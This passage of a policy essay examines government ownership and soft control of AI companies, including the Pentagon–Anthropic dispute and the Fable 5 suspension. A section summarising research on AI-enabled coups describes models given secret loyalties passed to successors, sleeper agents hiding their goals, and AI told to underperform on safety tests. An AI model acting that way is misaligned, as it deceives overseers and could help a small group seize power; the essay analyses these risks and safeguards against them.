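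Most of the deals in the wider portfolio are also incomplete. Of the 41 companies on the Cato Institute's list, 22 had only announced a deal, 15 had completed one and four had completed part of one, according to *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill*. A Senate defence bill would authorise the Pentagon to buy more stakes until 2037 in suppliers of minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries, but not in AI developers.

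### What a stake buys

Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion, pays $10 billion in dividends and has eight directors. The table compares three stakes in it with a golden share like the one in US Steel, rewritten to cover the release of new models.

| Government's holding | Dividend | Power over shareholder votes | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent, non-voting | $500 million | None | None |
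| 10 percent, voting | $1 billion | Can tip a close vote | None |
| 50 percent, with four directors | $5 billion | Can block a merger or anything else that needs a majority | Depends on the company's rules |
| Golden share covering releases | Nothing | None, apart from any listed vetoes | Yes |

The dividends would come to roughly $1.50, $3 and $15 each if shared among about 340 million Americans. The 10 percent holder would have even less influence than the table suggests if it promised to vote with the board, as in the Intel deal, or if a trust like Anthropic's chose most of the directors.

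A public fund that owns half of a company may still be unable to stop it from releasing a dangerous model. Shareholders do not usually vote on releases, so managers or the board would decide. If the board must approve each release, the four public directors can block one by voting no, because a tie defeats the proposal. But if managers may release a model unless the board forbids it, a tie defeats the order to halt, and the fund would need one more vote or a change in the rules.

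A golden share or a licensing law would give the government a veto without taking a large stake in the company. Ordinary shares are a good way to collect money from AI companies but a roundabout way to control what they release. Shares that come with a board seat do give the government broader influence, because a director hears about plans early and can question hiring, research and spending, which a veto over releases would not cover.

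### When the regulator is also a shareholder

Public stakes create the conflict of interest that Kalash warns of, since a government may go easy on a company whose profits it shares. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that this turns a neutral referee into one with "a personal stake in the teams". The Cato Institute reports that the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asks what the Pentagon would do if it owned shares in one supplier and a competitor offered a better price. A stake in Nvidia would create a similar conflict, because the government decides which of its chips may be exported.

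The temptation grows with the size of the stake. If a safety order cut the value of a $1 trillion company by a tenth, a government that owned 5 percent would lose $5 billion, and one that owned half would lose $50 billion. Under the Sanders plan, voters would lose money too. If the $7 trillion fund lost a tenth of its value, the planned payout would fall by about $100 a person, and politicians might hesitate to tell voters that safety measures were the reason.

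Officials' own investments can add a second conflict. Trump holds tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, according to CBS News. The White House says independent institutions manage his investments.

Supporters can reasonably reply that governments already gain from company profits through taxes, and that American public pension funds already own shares in many companies, as Sanders notes. Private owners also have a conflict of interest, since they profit from releasing a model while other people bear much of the risk. Sanders's bill would require commissioners to give up any shares in AI companies and to wait five years after leaving before working for one. As a different protection, Kalash suggests that governments could take small, openly disclosed, non-voting stakes and put the returns into a separate AI fund, so that the ordinary budget would not depend on those returns.

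These safeguards would protect the commissioners more than they would protect Congress, which would both spend the fund's money and write the safety laws. Kalash's version reduces that problem by keeping the sums small, but it gives up the public control that Sanders and Ackerman want. Full ownership would remove private investors from the decision and leave the government to police itself, which works only if public bodies obey safety rules. A country that wanted both money and control could separate them by creating a fund that holds non-voting shares and an independent regulator that can block a release but gains nothing from the company's profits.

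## The view that governments will take control without taking ownership

Sanders and Ackerman want the state to own AI companies so that the public can control them. Other writers expect governments to get most of the control they want without buying or seizing anything. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, two AI governance researchers, made this case in 2024 and called such control "soft nationalisation". They were forecasting what the US government would do, not recommending it.

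### Why they do not expect a takeover

For decades, American governments have treated military and technological superiority as a top priority. Private American companies lead in AI, which will matter more and more to national security. Cheng and Katzke infer that officials will insist on a say in what those companies do.

They do not think it will look like Aschenbrenner's Project, and they reject the comparison with the Manhattan Project as reductive. The government built the atomic bomb programme largely from nothing and with its own money, whereas frontier AI already had tens of thousands of workers, customers throughout the economy and, by their figure, more than $1 trillion in private funding.

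Cheng and Katzke's political argument is that American policymakers have favoured private provision since the 1980s and credit competition for the country's lead in AI. They also argue that the companies' size makes nationalisation impractical. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion in 2024, and their AI laboratories were closely tied to the rest of the business, so a state could not easily remove the laboratory and leave the company intact. Nvidia was worth $3 trillion, and Cheng and Katzke could not see how the government would lawfully acquire it or pay for it. They expected that any attempt would lead to huge lawsuits, crash share prices and perhaps end the United States' lead in AI.

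The political argument has weakened, because a government with deals for stakes in 41 companies is not held back by a dislike of public ownership. The practical argument has become stronger, because Anthropic alone was valued at $965 billion by June 2026 (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*).

Critics objected from the start that these reasons depend on AI being seen as an ordinary technology. If officials came to believe that superintelligence was close and might be catastrophic, they would find the money and Congress would change the law. Cheng and Katzke accept that this could happen, but they think the government mainly wants to control particular uses, such as hacking and weapons, and to keep the technology from China. Owning the companies would help little with either aim. Cheng and Katzke also expect officials to take perhaps three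 to five years to become as worried as AI researchers are, and to try lesser measures in the meantime.

### The measures they expect instead

Cheng and Katzke list 13 groups of measures, which they call policy levers. Officials might monitor a laboratory's daily work or help manage it. They might limit training runs, restrict who the laboratory can sell to, ration computing power or ban certain uses. Security rules could cover staff, research and the protection of models. The list also includes shareholdings and special taxes. The government would combine these measures as needed and use full nationalisation only as a last resort.

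Three invented scenarios show how far they think government control might go. In the first, set in 2027, China and Saudi Arabia lure away hundreds of American researchers with enormous salaries, and Washington needs only a low level of control. In the second, set in 2029, Chinese advances in autonomous weapons lead the government to draw the laboratories into defence work. The government acquires a company outright only in the third, set in 2035. It takes over a biotechnology start-up whose AI has made it easy to design lethal viruses, but leaves the large AI developers in private hands.

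The forecast is hard to disprove because almost anything between ordinary regulation and a merger of the laboratories would fit it. One part is easier to disprove, the prediction that the government will avoid measures that slow American research unless rivals such as China agree to slow down too.

According to a related argument from early 2025, governments exist largely to protect national security, so they will move to control AGI once they grasp how much power it offers. National security officials will probably see this before elected politicians do, and they may not need a formal order, at least at first. Two officials could visit each leading laboratory and explain that their superiors would like to follow its progress. If they also mentioned the laws on exporting military technology, the company would be unwise to refuse.

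The historical evidence for this argument is mixed. The United States greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons and had some success with missiles, but it failed to contain strong encryption, which is software and easy to copy. AI models are also easy to copy, although training and running the best ones takes a great many chips. The argument does not establish whether governments would act in time, or whether anyone should want them to, given the trade-off between safety and concentrated power.

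### What American law lets the government compel

Five powers matter most, and they differ in what they can make a company do.

Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, a company must generally accept priority orders for national defence and fill them first. The president can also allocate scarce materials, services and facilities, which for AI might mean reserving computing power for a military project. Another section lets the government demand information. President Joe Biden used it in a 2023 order that made developers report their largest training runs and safety test results, which Trump revoked in January 2025. It is much less clear that the act could force a developer to make something new. The act's regulations let a supplier turn down an order for an item it does not supply, and a developer could argue that a model stripped of its safeguards is such an item.

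Procurement terms are the conditions a government department attaches to its own purchases. The department can demand certain security measures or the freedom to use a product as it likes, and refuse to buy if the supplier doesn't agree. A supplier can reject these terms if it can afford to lose the contract. Many of the leading AI developers can afford to, because they sell mostly to businesses and consumers.

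A supply chain risk designation makes refusal more expensive. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, can remove a designated supplier's products from its systems and forbid its contractors to use them in work for the department. The defence secretary can act under a statute written for the department or under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers federal agencies more generally. Both laws are meant to protect what the government buys from sabotage and tampering.

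Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technical information abroad. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export too. Commerce can impose the requirement on a single company by private letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation. Just Security notes that Commerce has done this fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

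Emergency powers come mainly from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Once the president has declared an emergency over a foreign threat, the government can block transactions in property in which foreigners have an interest. That could cut off an AI company's foreign customers or investors, but it gives the government little control over the company's domestic business. The act also exempts trade in "informational materials", which might include what a model writes. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* judges the act an even weaker basis than export law for restricting access to a model.

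All five powers are better suited to stopping a company than to directing it. An official can forbid a sale with one letter, but it is much harder to get researchers to build a system they object to, since they can resign.

### Where those powers stop

The main precedent against a president who goes further involved control without ownership. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies still owned the mills, and their executives continued to run them on the government's behalf. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had rejected such a power in 1947.

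Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in that case became the usual test of presidential power. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's wishes. A presidential order to take over OpenAI without authorisation from Congress would therefore be highly vulnerable to legal challenge. The five powers above are legally safer because Congress granted them, so a court would mostly consider what the wording of each statute allows. The ruling would not stop Congress from nationalising a company by law.

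The Fifth Amendment would then require the government to pay fair compensation, which it can owe even for a temporary takeover. The government took over coal mines during the Second World War to end a strike, and in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951) the Supreme Court made it pay one operator for losses incurred under government control.

Owners usually get no compensation when regulation only makes their business less profitable. Since *Penn Central* (1978), courts have weighed the size of the loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected and the nature of the government's action, and owners seldom win. The duty to compensate therefore gives officials a strong reason to give orders rather than take ownership. Buying a frontier developer could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, while ordering it to withdraw a model may cost the Treasury nothing.

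### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Department of Defense began using Claude, Anthropic's AI models, in March 2025, under a usage policy written for government customers. That September it insisted that the models be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up all but two of its restrictions, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines attack without a human decision. This account comes from the company's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

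In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to accept his terms. If it refused, he might designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the model on those terms. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was too risky to use and the second that it was too important to do without. Amodei refused. On 4 March Hegseth sent the company two notices designating it a supply chain risk, one under each of the two statutes. The department began removing Claude from its systems, and its contractors could no longer use the model in their work for it. The government issued no order under the Defense Production Act.

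Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts, which reached opposite conclusions. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation made under the department's own statute and found that officials had violated the company's right to free speech. She wrote that they wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising the government, as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

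On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority held that the company's good intentions were irrelevant, though it did not doubt them. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat a contractor's honest enforcement of its restrictions as a supply chain risk.

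The majority's reading could also affect other major developers, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had announced no decision by early December. For now the department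 can keep excluding Claude, though the ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government.

Cheng and Katzke were right about the method, since officials who wanted something from an AI company used contract terms and old statutes and did not try to take the company over. But the officials did not get control. Anthropic kept its two limits, and the department lost a model it had wanted to use more freely. An owner with the right to direct the company could have rewritten the usage policy.

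The forecast also assumes that officials use these powers to address security concerns. Lin's findings suggest officials can also use the powers to punish a critic. If so, how much control a company faces may depend as much on its relations with the administration as on the danger of its models.

### How the government took Fable 5 offline

Government action directly caused the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic had released the model earlier that month as a public version of Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Fable had extra safeguards to keep users from accessing those abilities.

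At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. The order did not cover Americans, but *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality. Within hours, the company had withdrawn the models from everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the order as the only reason for the withdrawal.

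The two sides disagree about whether the order was justified. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards and use abilities that amounted to a cyber weapon. He said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. CNN identified the partner as Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had uncovered only a few minor weaknesses, all already known, and that other public models could find them too. Commerce reportedly had no plans to restrict those models.

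It was also unclear whether the law allowed the order. Fable's users send questions over the internet and get answers back, but they never receive the model itself. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that as an export of the model's technology, and points out that Commerce had previously classed cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, even though its order covered foreigners of every nationality.

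Commerce could answer that access allows distillation, which Anthropic itself has complained about. That is a real danger, but for ordinary software, the export rules do not count giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export of its human-readable code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct that code from the program.

The dispute ended before any court had settled the matter. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Three days later Commerce let selected organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. According to Ghaffary and Eastland, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to deal with security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models.

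The effects also reached OpenAI, which had received no such letter. At the administration's request, it first released its GPT-5.6 model only to partners the government had approved, though it objected that this should not become "the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

This is the best evidence so far for the soft nationalisation thesis. Officials who owned no part of either company decided who could use its newest model. They also moved quickly, which weakens the objection that governments are bound to act too late. However, they were responding to a fault in a product already on sale. The episode also counts against the prediction that Washington would avoid slowing its own industry. Rozenshtein warned that a ban on foreign staff could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem and, if it lasted, make it very hard for American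 laboratories to recruit abroad.

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration's next step was a voluntary agreement with AI companies that appears to have no legal force. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended, and to try to prevent their models from hacking into systems, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

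On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Five days earlier, he had ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force. The other members are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing in the announcement that gave the Force power to enforce the Accord.

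According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), the Force has 120 days to study the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do, with its report expected in early 2027. It had started work by 16 October, when *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Force had told AI laboratories to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". On 12 November its members discussed national standards for these reports, and ways for banks, energy companies and other essential businesses to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences (CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*).

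A meeting between officials and the companies on 3 December produced deadlines for the Accord. Each company is to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

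Taken alone, these commitments are weaker than ordinary regulation. The companies hire the auditors, and the published terms set no penalty for missing a date. But the government asking for the commitments had already shut off one signatory's best model and was still excluding that company from military work, so a company might reasonably doubt that the request was optional. If companies miss the first deadlines and the government does nothing, that will be fairly good evidence that the Accord gives it little control.

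### How China directs its companies

China's Communist Party has much more practice at controlling companies that it does not own. Most of its methods predate the current AI boom.

The most direct form of control is permission to operate. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The service's output must also reflect "core socialist values". This standing procedure covers the whole industry and extends to political speech, unlike the hold that the US government improvised on one company's models in June 2026.

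The Party also has people inside companies. Its rules call for a Party branch wherever at least three members work, and company law requires firms to accommodate one. In some important businesses the state also takes a "special management share". In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. The stake brings in little money. It resembles the golden share in US Steel, but it mainly concerns what people can read and watch.

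Other pressure is less formal. In November 2020, days after Jack Ma criticised financial regulators, officials halted what would have been the largest stock market listing in history, that of his payments company, Ant Group. Other founders learned from this without any state body having to acquire the company. Officials also guide firms through subsidised computing power and advice on which foreign chips to avoid. A 2017 law obliges every organisation to assist the intelligence services.

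The American and Chinese governments' tools for controlling AI companies look increasingly alike, but companies have a better chance of resisting them in the United States. Anthropic sued the US defence department, won in one court and went on selling to other customers. China's courts answer to the Communist Party, and a large technology company there would take an extraordinary risk by suing the government. The American measures that most resemble Chinese practice are those that no court reviews, such as the request that limited the release of GPT-5.6.

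### Control without a public decision

A law to nationalise a company has to specify who will run it and what powers they will have, as the Sanders bill does for its commission. Legislators can object to any of these terms before the law takes effect.

Soft control can grow without such a moment. The Fable order was a private letter, and the public could read it only because Bloomberg published it four days later. In January, the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of American technology, which suggests that its members doubted existing law went that far. Commerce issued the order without waiting for the Senate to act on the bill.

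It is also hard to tell who holds the resulting power. Lutnick decided when Fable could return, Hegseth decided whether defence contractors could use Claude, and Clayton's group oversees the promises in the Accord. Each has a limited task, but all work for the president, who can dismiss them. Together, their decisions could give him more influence over AI than Congress voted to grant, even though each decision looks like a small extension of an existing power.

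This form of control has one advantage over ownership, which is that a private company can challenge the government in court. Anthropic could sue the Pentagon because it was not part of the government, and a nationalised laboratory would not have had that independence. Officials can also reverse an order much more easily than a takeover, as they did with Fable after 18 days. But the legal protection depends on a company's willingness to sue, and Anthropic, with its newest products offline, negotiated over Fable instead.

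Rozenshtein wants Congress to decide whether frontier models should need a licence and, if so, to set the standards and the procedure. Amodei had asked for something similar, with safeguards against political favouritism, days before the letter arrived. Congress has passed no such law. Anthropic and the Commerce Department decide the "protocols and standards" for the company's future models, and neither has to publish what they agree.

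## The case against: concentrated power and poor state management

Opponents of a government project argue that if it succeeded, nobody could restrain the people in charge of it. They also argue that the state would run it badly. Both could be true of the same project. It might achieve far less than competing companies would have and still be ahead of everyone else in the country, because the state had closed or absorbed its rivals.

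### How one project concentrates power

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson set out the argument about power in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They consider merging all Western developers or closing all but the leader, and use "Western" to mean roughly "American".

A merger would give one organisation the staff, chips and money that several now share. It would also remove the outsiders best placed to notice misconduct. A rival company employs engineers who can tell when a competitor's safety claims are doubtful, and it has a commercial reason to expose them. Competition encourages developers to guarantee that their AI serves its users and does not quietly favour its maker, but a sole developer would lose no customers to a rival if it broke that promise.

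Customers would probably get less access to advanced AI, because competition pushes companies to sell better products sooner, to more people and at lower prices. Hadshar and Davidson expect AI to become so useful that people without it would have far less power than people with it. In the online discussion of *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, one participant objected that a monopolist would still want to sell its models, and could charge a great deal for them. The reply was that the monopolist could earn this money from weaker models and keep the best for itself, which would help it stay ahead.

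The same participant pointed out that AI researchers would have only one possible employer, which could lower their pay. It would also weaken their position in a dispute about safety. A researcher at OpenAI who objects to a decision can threaten to join Anthropic, but resigning from a merged project would mean giving up frontier work in the United States.

A single project would also be closer to the government. The president has limited time, so he and his officials could involve themselves much more deeply in one project than in six. The project would gain access to state resources other than AI, and the project and the government would become less able to check each other.

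How much this matters depends on what would have happened otherwise. If rising costs were going to leave one company at the frontier anyway, a government project would only replace one monopoly with another. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that costs alone would have this effect. If AGI cost each developer $100 billion and the market was worth $250 billion in revenue, two developers could split the revenue and each make a profit of $25 billion. The researchers worry more about a company whose AI speeds up its own research until nobody can catch up. One remedy they suggest is to make the leader sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model.

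They conclude that centralising is probably bad overall because of the risk from concentrated power, but they are very unsure. Their judgement assumes that centralising would do little to reduce the danger of losing control of AI, partly because China would probably speed up in response. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its designers did not intend, below 10 percent. Someone who put it at 50 percent could accept everything they say about power and still want a single project, provided it made that catastrophe much less likely. *AI centralization and the one ring*, an essay that deliberately gives only the reasons to worry about a single project, concedes that many separate developers may find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

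Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. In a later comment on *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, someone who appears to be one of the two wrote that they had become more worried about racing and thought two projects would probably be better than one or six.

### Why rulers have needed other people

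*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, explains how concentrated power could lead to a seizure of the state. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight for him, officials to carry out his orders and workers to keep the economy going. If enough of them refuse, he loses power. More than 200 coups still succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but few were in mature democracies, where soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.

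AI could make these people unnecessary if it surpassed the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking and planning, and could control robots well enough to replace soldiers. In April 2025 the three researchers wrote that this would require AI much more capable than the systems of the time, though many experts thought it plausible within five or ten years. If such systems used computing power as efficiently as the human brain does, a company might run millions or even billions of copies by 2030.

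One danger is that the AI would be openly loyal to a single leader. Tension with a rival country could push the armed forces to replace soldiers with robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state. If nobody has settled which comes first, the robots may carry out an illegal order that soldiers would have refused. A president could defend his demand for obedience by pointing out that he is the commander-in-chief.

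A hidden loyalty would be harder to discover. A chief executive who had replaced most of his engineers with AI could tell those systems to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model could pass the loyalty on to its successors, some of which might eventually control military equipment. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. The three authors described such deception as basic and easy to detect, but they feared that inspectors would fall behind if a company's AI became much better than the inspectors' own.

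A small group could also gain power by having sole access to the best AI. It could break into many military systems at once, design weapons without human engineers who might report the work, or get far better political advice than its opponents. It might tell the AI to perform poorly in safety tests so that nobody outside the group knew what the system could do.

### Routes through a state and through a company

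Most of these routes are open to both public officials and company executives, though in different forms.

| Route to power | Through a state | Through a company |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient military AI | A head of state or commander orders it to seize power | Closed while executives have no authority over the armed forces |
| Hidden loyalties | An official has them inserted, most easily in a state project | An executive puts them into models that the armed forces later use |
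| Hacking | Officials with sole access to the best hacking AI take over the state's own weapons | An executive with the same access attacks those weapons from outside |
| Secret weapons programme | A head of state misuses military purchasing to equip a personal guard | An executive converts robot factories to make weapons |
| Older methods | A leader uses AI to sway elections, watch opponents and prosecute them selectively | An executive uses AI to convince officers that a coup has already succeeded |

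Nationalisation would not close the routes in the last column, because the head of a government project would have much the same opportunities as a chief executive. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar illustrate this with a fictional scenario set in 2030. The US government combines frontier development in "Project Prometheus" and appoints Dr Nathan Reeves to run it. Reeves gradually replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Fearing that the Pentagon will misuse his work, he has these systems build a secret loyalty to him into every later system, including those that control the army's drones and tanks. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House.

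The story also shows why a monopoly makes hidden loyalties more dangerous. No outside organisation understands the technology well enough to inspect it, and if the project inspects itself, it may have to rely on AI that shares the loyalty. If several developers were at about the same level, the armed forces could use one company's AI to monitor another's. If they had only one supplier, a hidden loyalty or security flaw in its AI could affect every system they had.

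### What constitutional checks depend on

Supporters of a government project can reply that companies are no safer. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar largely agree. They think the people most likely to attempt such a coup are heads of AI developers, heads of state and military officials, and they see a serious risk even if several companies have similar abilities. Competition could help a plotter in one respect, since a chief executive can use a fierce race as an excuse to skip checks that might reveal a hidden loyalty.

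Supporters can also point to the courts and elections that Aschenbrenner relied on, but these checks depend on people who are willing to enforce them. A court has no troops of its own, so it can restrain a president only if officials and officers obey its rulings. That might stop working if AI loyal to the president took over their jobs. The supporters' argument is therefore persuasive while people still do most of this work, but it becomes weaker as AI replaces them.

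Keeping AI companies separate from the state can let each check the other. A chief executive planning a coup would have to defeat a government with its own forces, and perhaps with AI from another company. A president planning one would need the cooperation of companies that can refuse, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon, though the government could look for a more compliant supplier. If the state owned every supplier, there would be no independent company to refuse.

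The money from AI could also make a government less accountable. Political scientists have found that governments often answer less to their citizens when they can rely on oil revenue instead of taxes, and the three researchers fear that AI revenue could have the same effect. This concern applies to any plan for the state to collect a large share of AI profits, whether through ownership or special taxes on private developers.

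### Safeguards against a takeover

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone insert hidden loyalties or get around a developer's security. Independent auditors would search for such loyalties, with access to the model's internal workings, training data and training code. Different teams would control different stages of development. Developers would store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, so they could tell if anyone had altered it.

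Military safeguards would aim to prevent any one person from commanding enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. Large groups of weapons could require orders from several officers, or each officer could control only a few. The military would buy from several suppliers whose systems did not all depend on the same developer's AI. A more speculative rule would bar fully autonomous weapons from firing on the country's own citizens.

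Sharing AI widely makes a coup harder but can give terrorists dangerous tools. The three researchers would therefore vary access according to what the AI can do. People who protect critical systems would get the best hacking AI first, while several independent groups monitored how they used it. AI that gives strategic advice could usually go to the public, or at least to legislators from all the major parties.

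They would avoid centralising development unless it was necessary to reduce other risks. If a government centralised it anyway, they would prefer a public-private partnership to nationalisation, with oversight by legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries. Several organisations would be free to sell access to the project's models. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that the project could also face limits on making money, buying advertisements, investing in media companies and lobbying politicians.

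A powerful project might ignore limits placed on it. A company with competitors has to offer good access to its models or lose customers, but a monopoly does so only while someone can enforce a rule requiring it. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that seemed nearly robust enough.

*AI-Enabled Coups* is somewhat more hopeful. Many leaders might seize power only if it were easy, so even safeguards that a determined plotter could remove might deter them. Leaders also have reason to agree on safeguards now, because none knows who will later be in a position to take over.

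Even the rule that AI should obey the law is hard to apply in a constitutional crisis, when the president and the courts may disagree about what the law requires. Training AI to side with the president would help him seize power, while training it to defer completely to a court could let the judges do so. The researchers have no full solution, and recommend testing the rules on as many awkward cases as possible before anyone relies on them.

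### Thierer's case against state management

The second argument applies even if no one tries to seize power. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argues that governments are bad at managing new technology. Companies find out what works by trying different ideas, and those that choose badly lose money to those that choose well. If the state took over, officials would have to decide which firms, technical methods and uses to support. Thierer points out that a few years ago the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI firms. Officials choosing national champions then might well have missed them.

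He also expects political favouritism. Companies would compete for officials' approval rather than for customers, and then use government protection to keep out newcomers. OECD reports describe state-owned companies that suffer from political interference, unclear responsibility and the use of company money or jobs to reward allies.

Thierer's main historical example is American aviation. The economist Alfred Kahn warned in 1971 that a regulator responsible for an industry's performance tends to confuse the public interest with that of the existing companies. President Jimmy Carter later appointed him to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares. Kahn decided that the board favoured the airlines so strongly that abolishing it was the only effective way to help passengers, and he worked with the administration and Congress to dismantle it.

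Thierer thinks nationalisation would also weaken the United States against foreign competitors, because the country's lead came from private investment and the freedom to experiment. He thinks the best answer to centralised rivals is more competition at home, and that broad taxes or general rules can deal with particular problems.

Thierer's last concern is also about concentrated power. People increasingly use AI to find information and form opinions, so a government that controlled the models could influence what they read and write, and a president could benefit from that without a coup. Thierer cites Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. He also quotes Greg Lukianoff, the head of a free-speech group, who warns that a government monopoly could "distort the production of knowledge itself".

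Not all of Thierer's evidence is about public ownership. The airlines were private companies, so their history is at least as strong an argument against licensing AI developers as against nationalising them. He also treats small government stakes and full ownership as versions of the same mistake, though they give the state very different amounts of control. The OECD's findings are more relevant to nationalisation, but they concern ordinary state companies and do not show how well a state would run a research project.

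Thierer's case also depends on society being able to recover from failures. Competition improves most products because customers can abandon the bad ones and companies can try again. People who fear the control problem doubt that society would get a second chance after losing control of a very powerful AI. He does not address that fear, which is the main reason many of his opponents want central control.

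### One project compared with the best of several

A contributor to the discussion of *Should there be just one western AGI project?* argues that a single project would probably be worse managed than the best of several competing companies, whether or not politicians interfere. The speed of AI research depends on thousands of small decisions, such as whom to hire and promote, which data to collect and how to fix a failing training run. A badly run organisation might therefore make less progress than a well-run one with a tenth of its budget.

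If the quality of an organisation's management is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, a single project would score 50 on average, while the best of five independent companies would average about 83. The average is higher because five attempts give a better chance of at least one very good result.

The calculation exaggerates the advantage of competition in two ways. A merged project would have far more computing power than any one company, which could make up for worse management. The government could also build the project around the company with the best record. But that company may not still be the best in three years, and without competitors this would be harder to notice. The calculation also treats quality as a single number, although the company that makes the fastest progress may be careless about safety.

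History offers few clear tests of whether centralisation slows research. The Manhattan Project was centralised and fast, but one participant in the discussion argued that it is a poor comparison because there was hardly any Western work on the bomb for it to replace. The participant suggested nuclear fusion as a better one. Researchers tried many fusion designs in the 1960s, but governments then concentrated their money on large tokamaks, ring-shaped machines that hold hot gas in place with magnets, and progress slowed greatly. Another participant replied that the real obstacles were probably materials and magnets, and that fusion may have become centralised because it was so difficult. Neither could settle the point, so fusion is only weak evidence that centralisation causes stagnation, though it does illustrate the risk of committing nearly all the money to one design.

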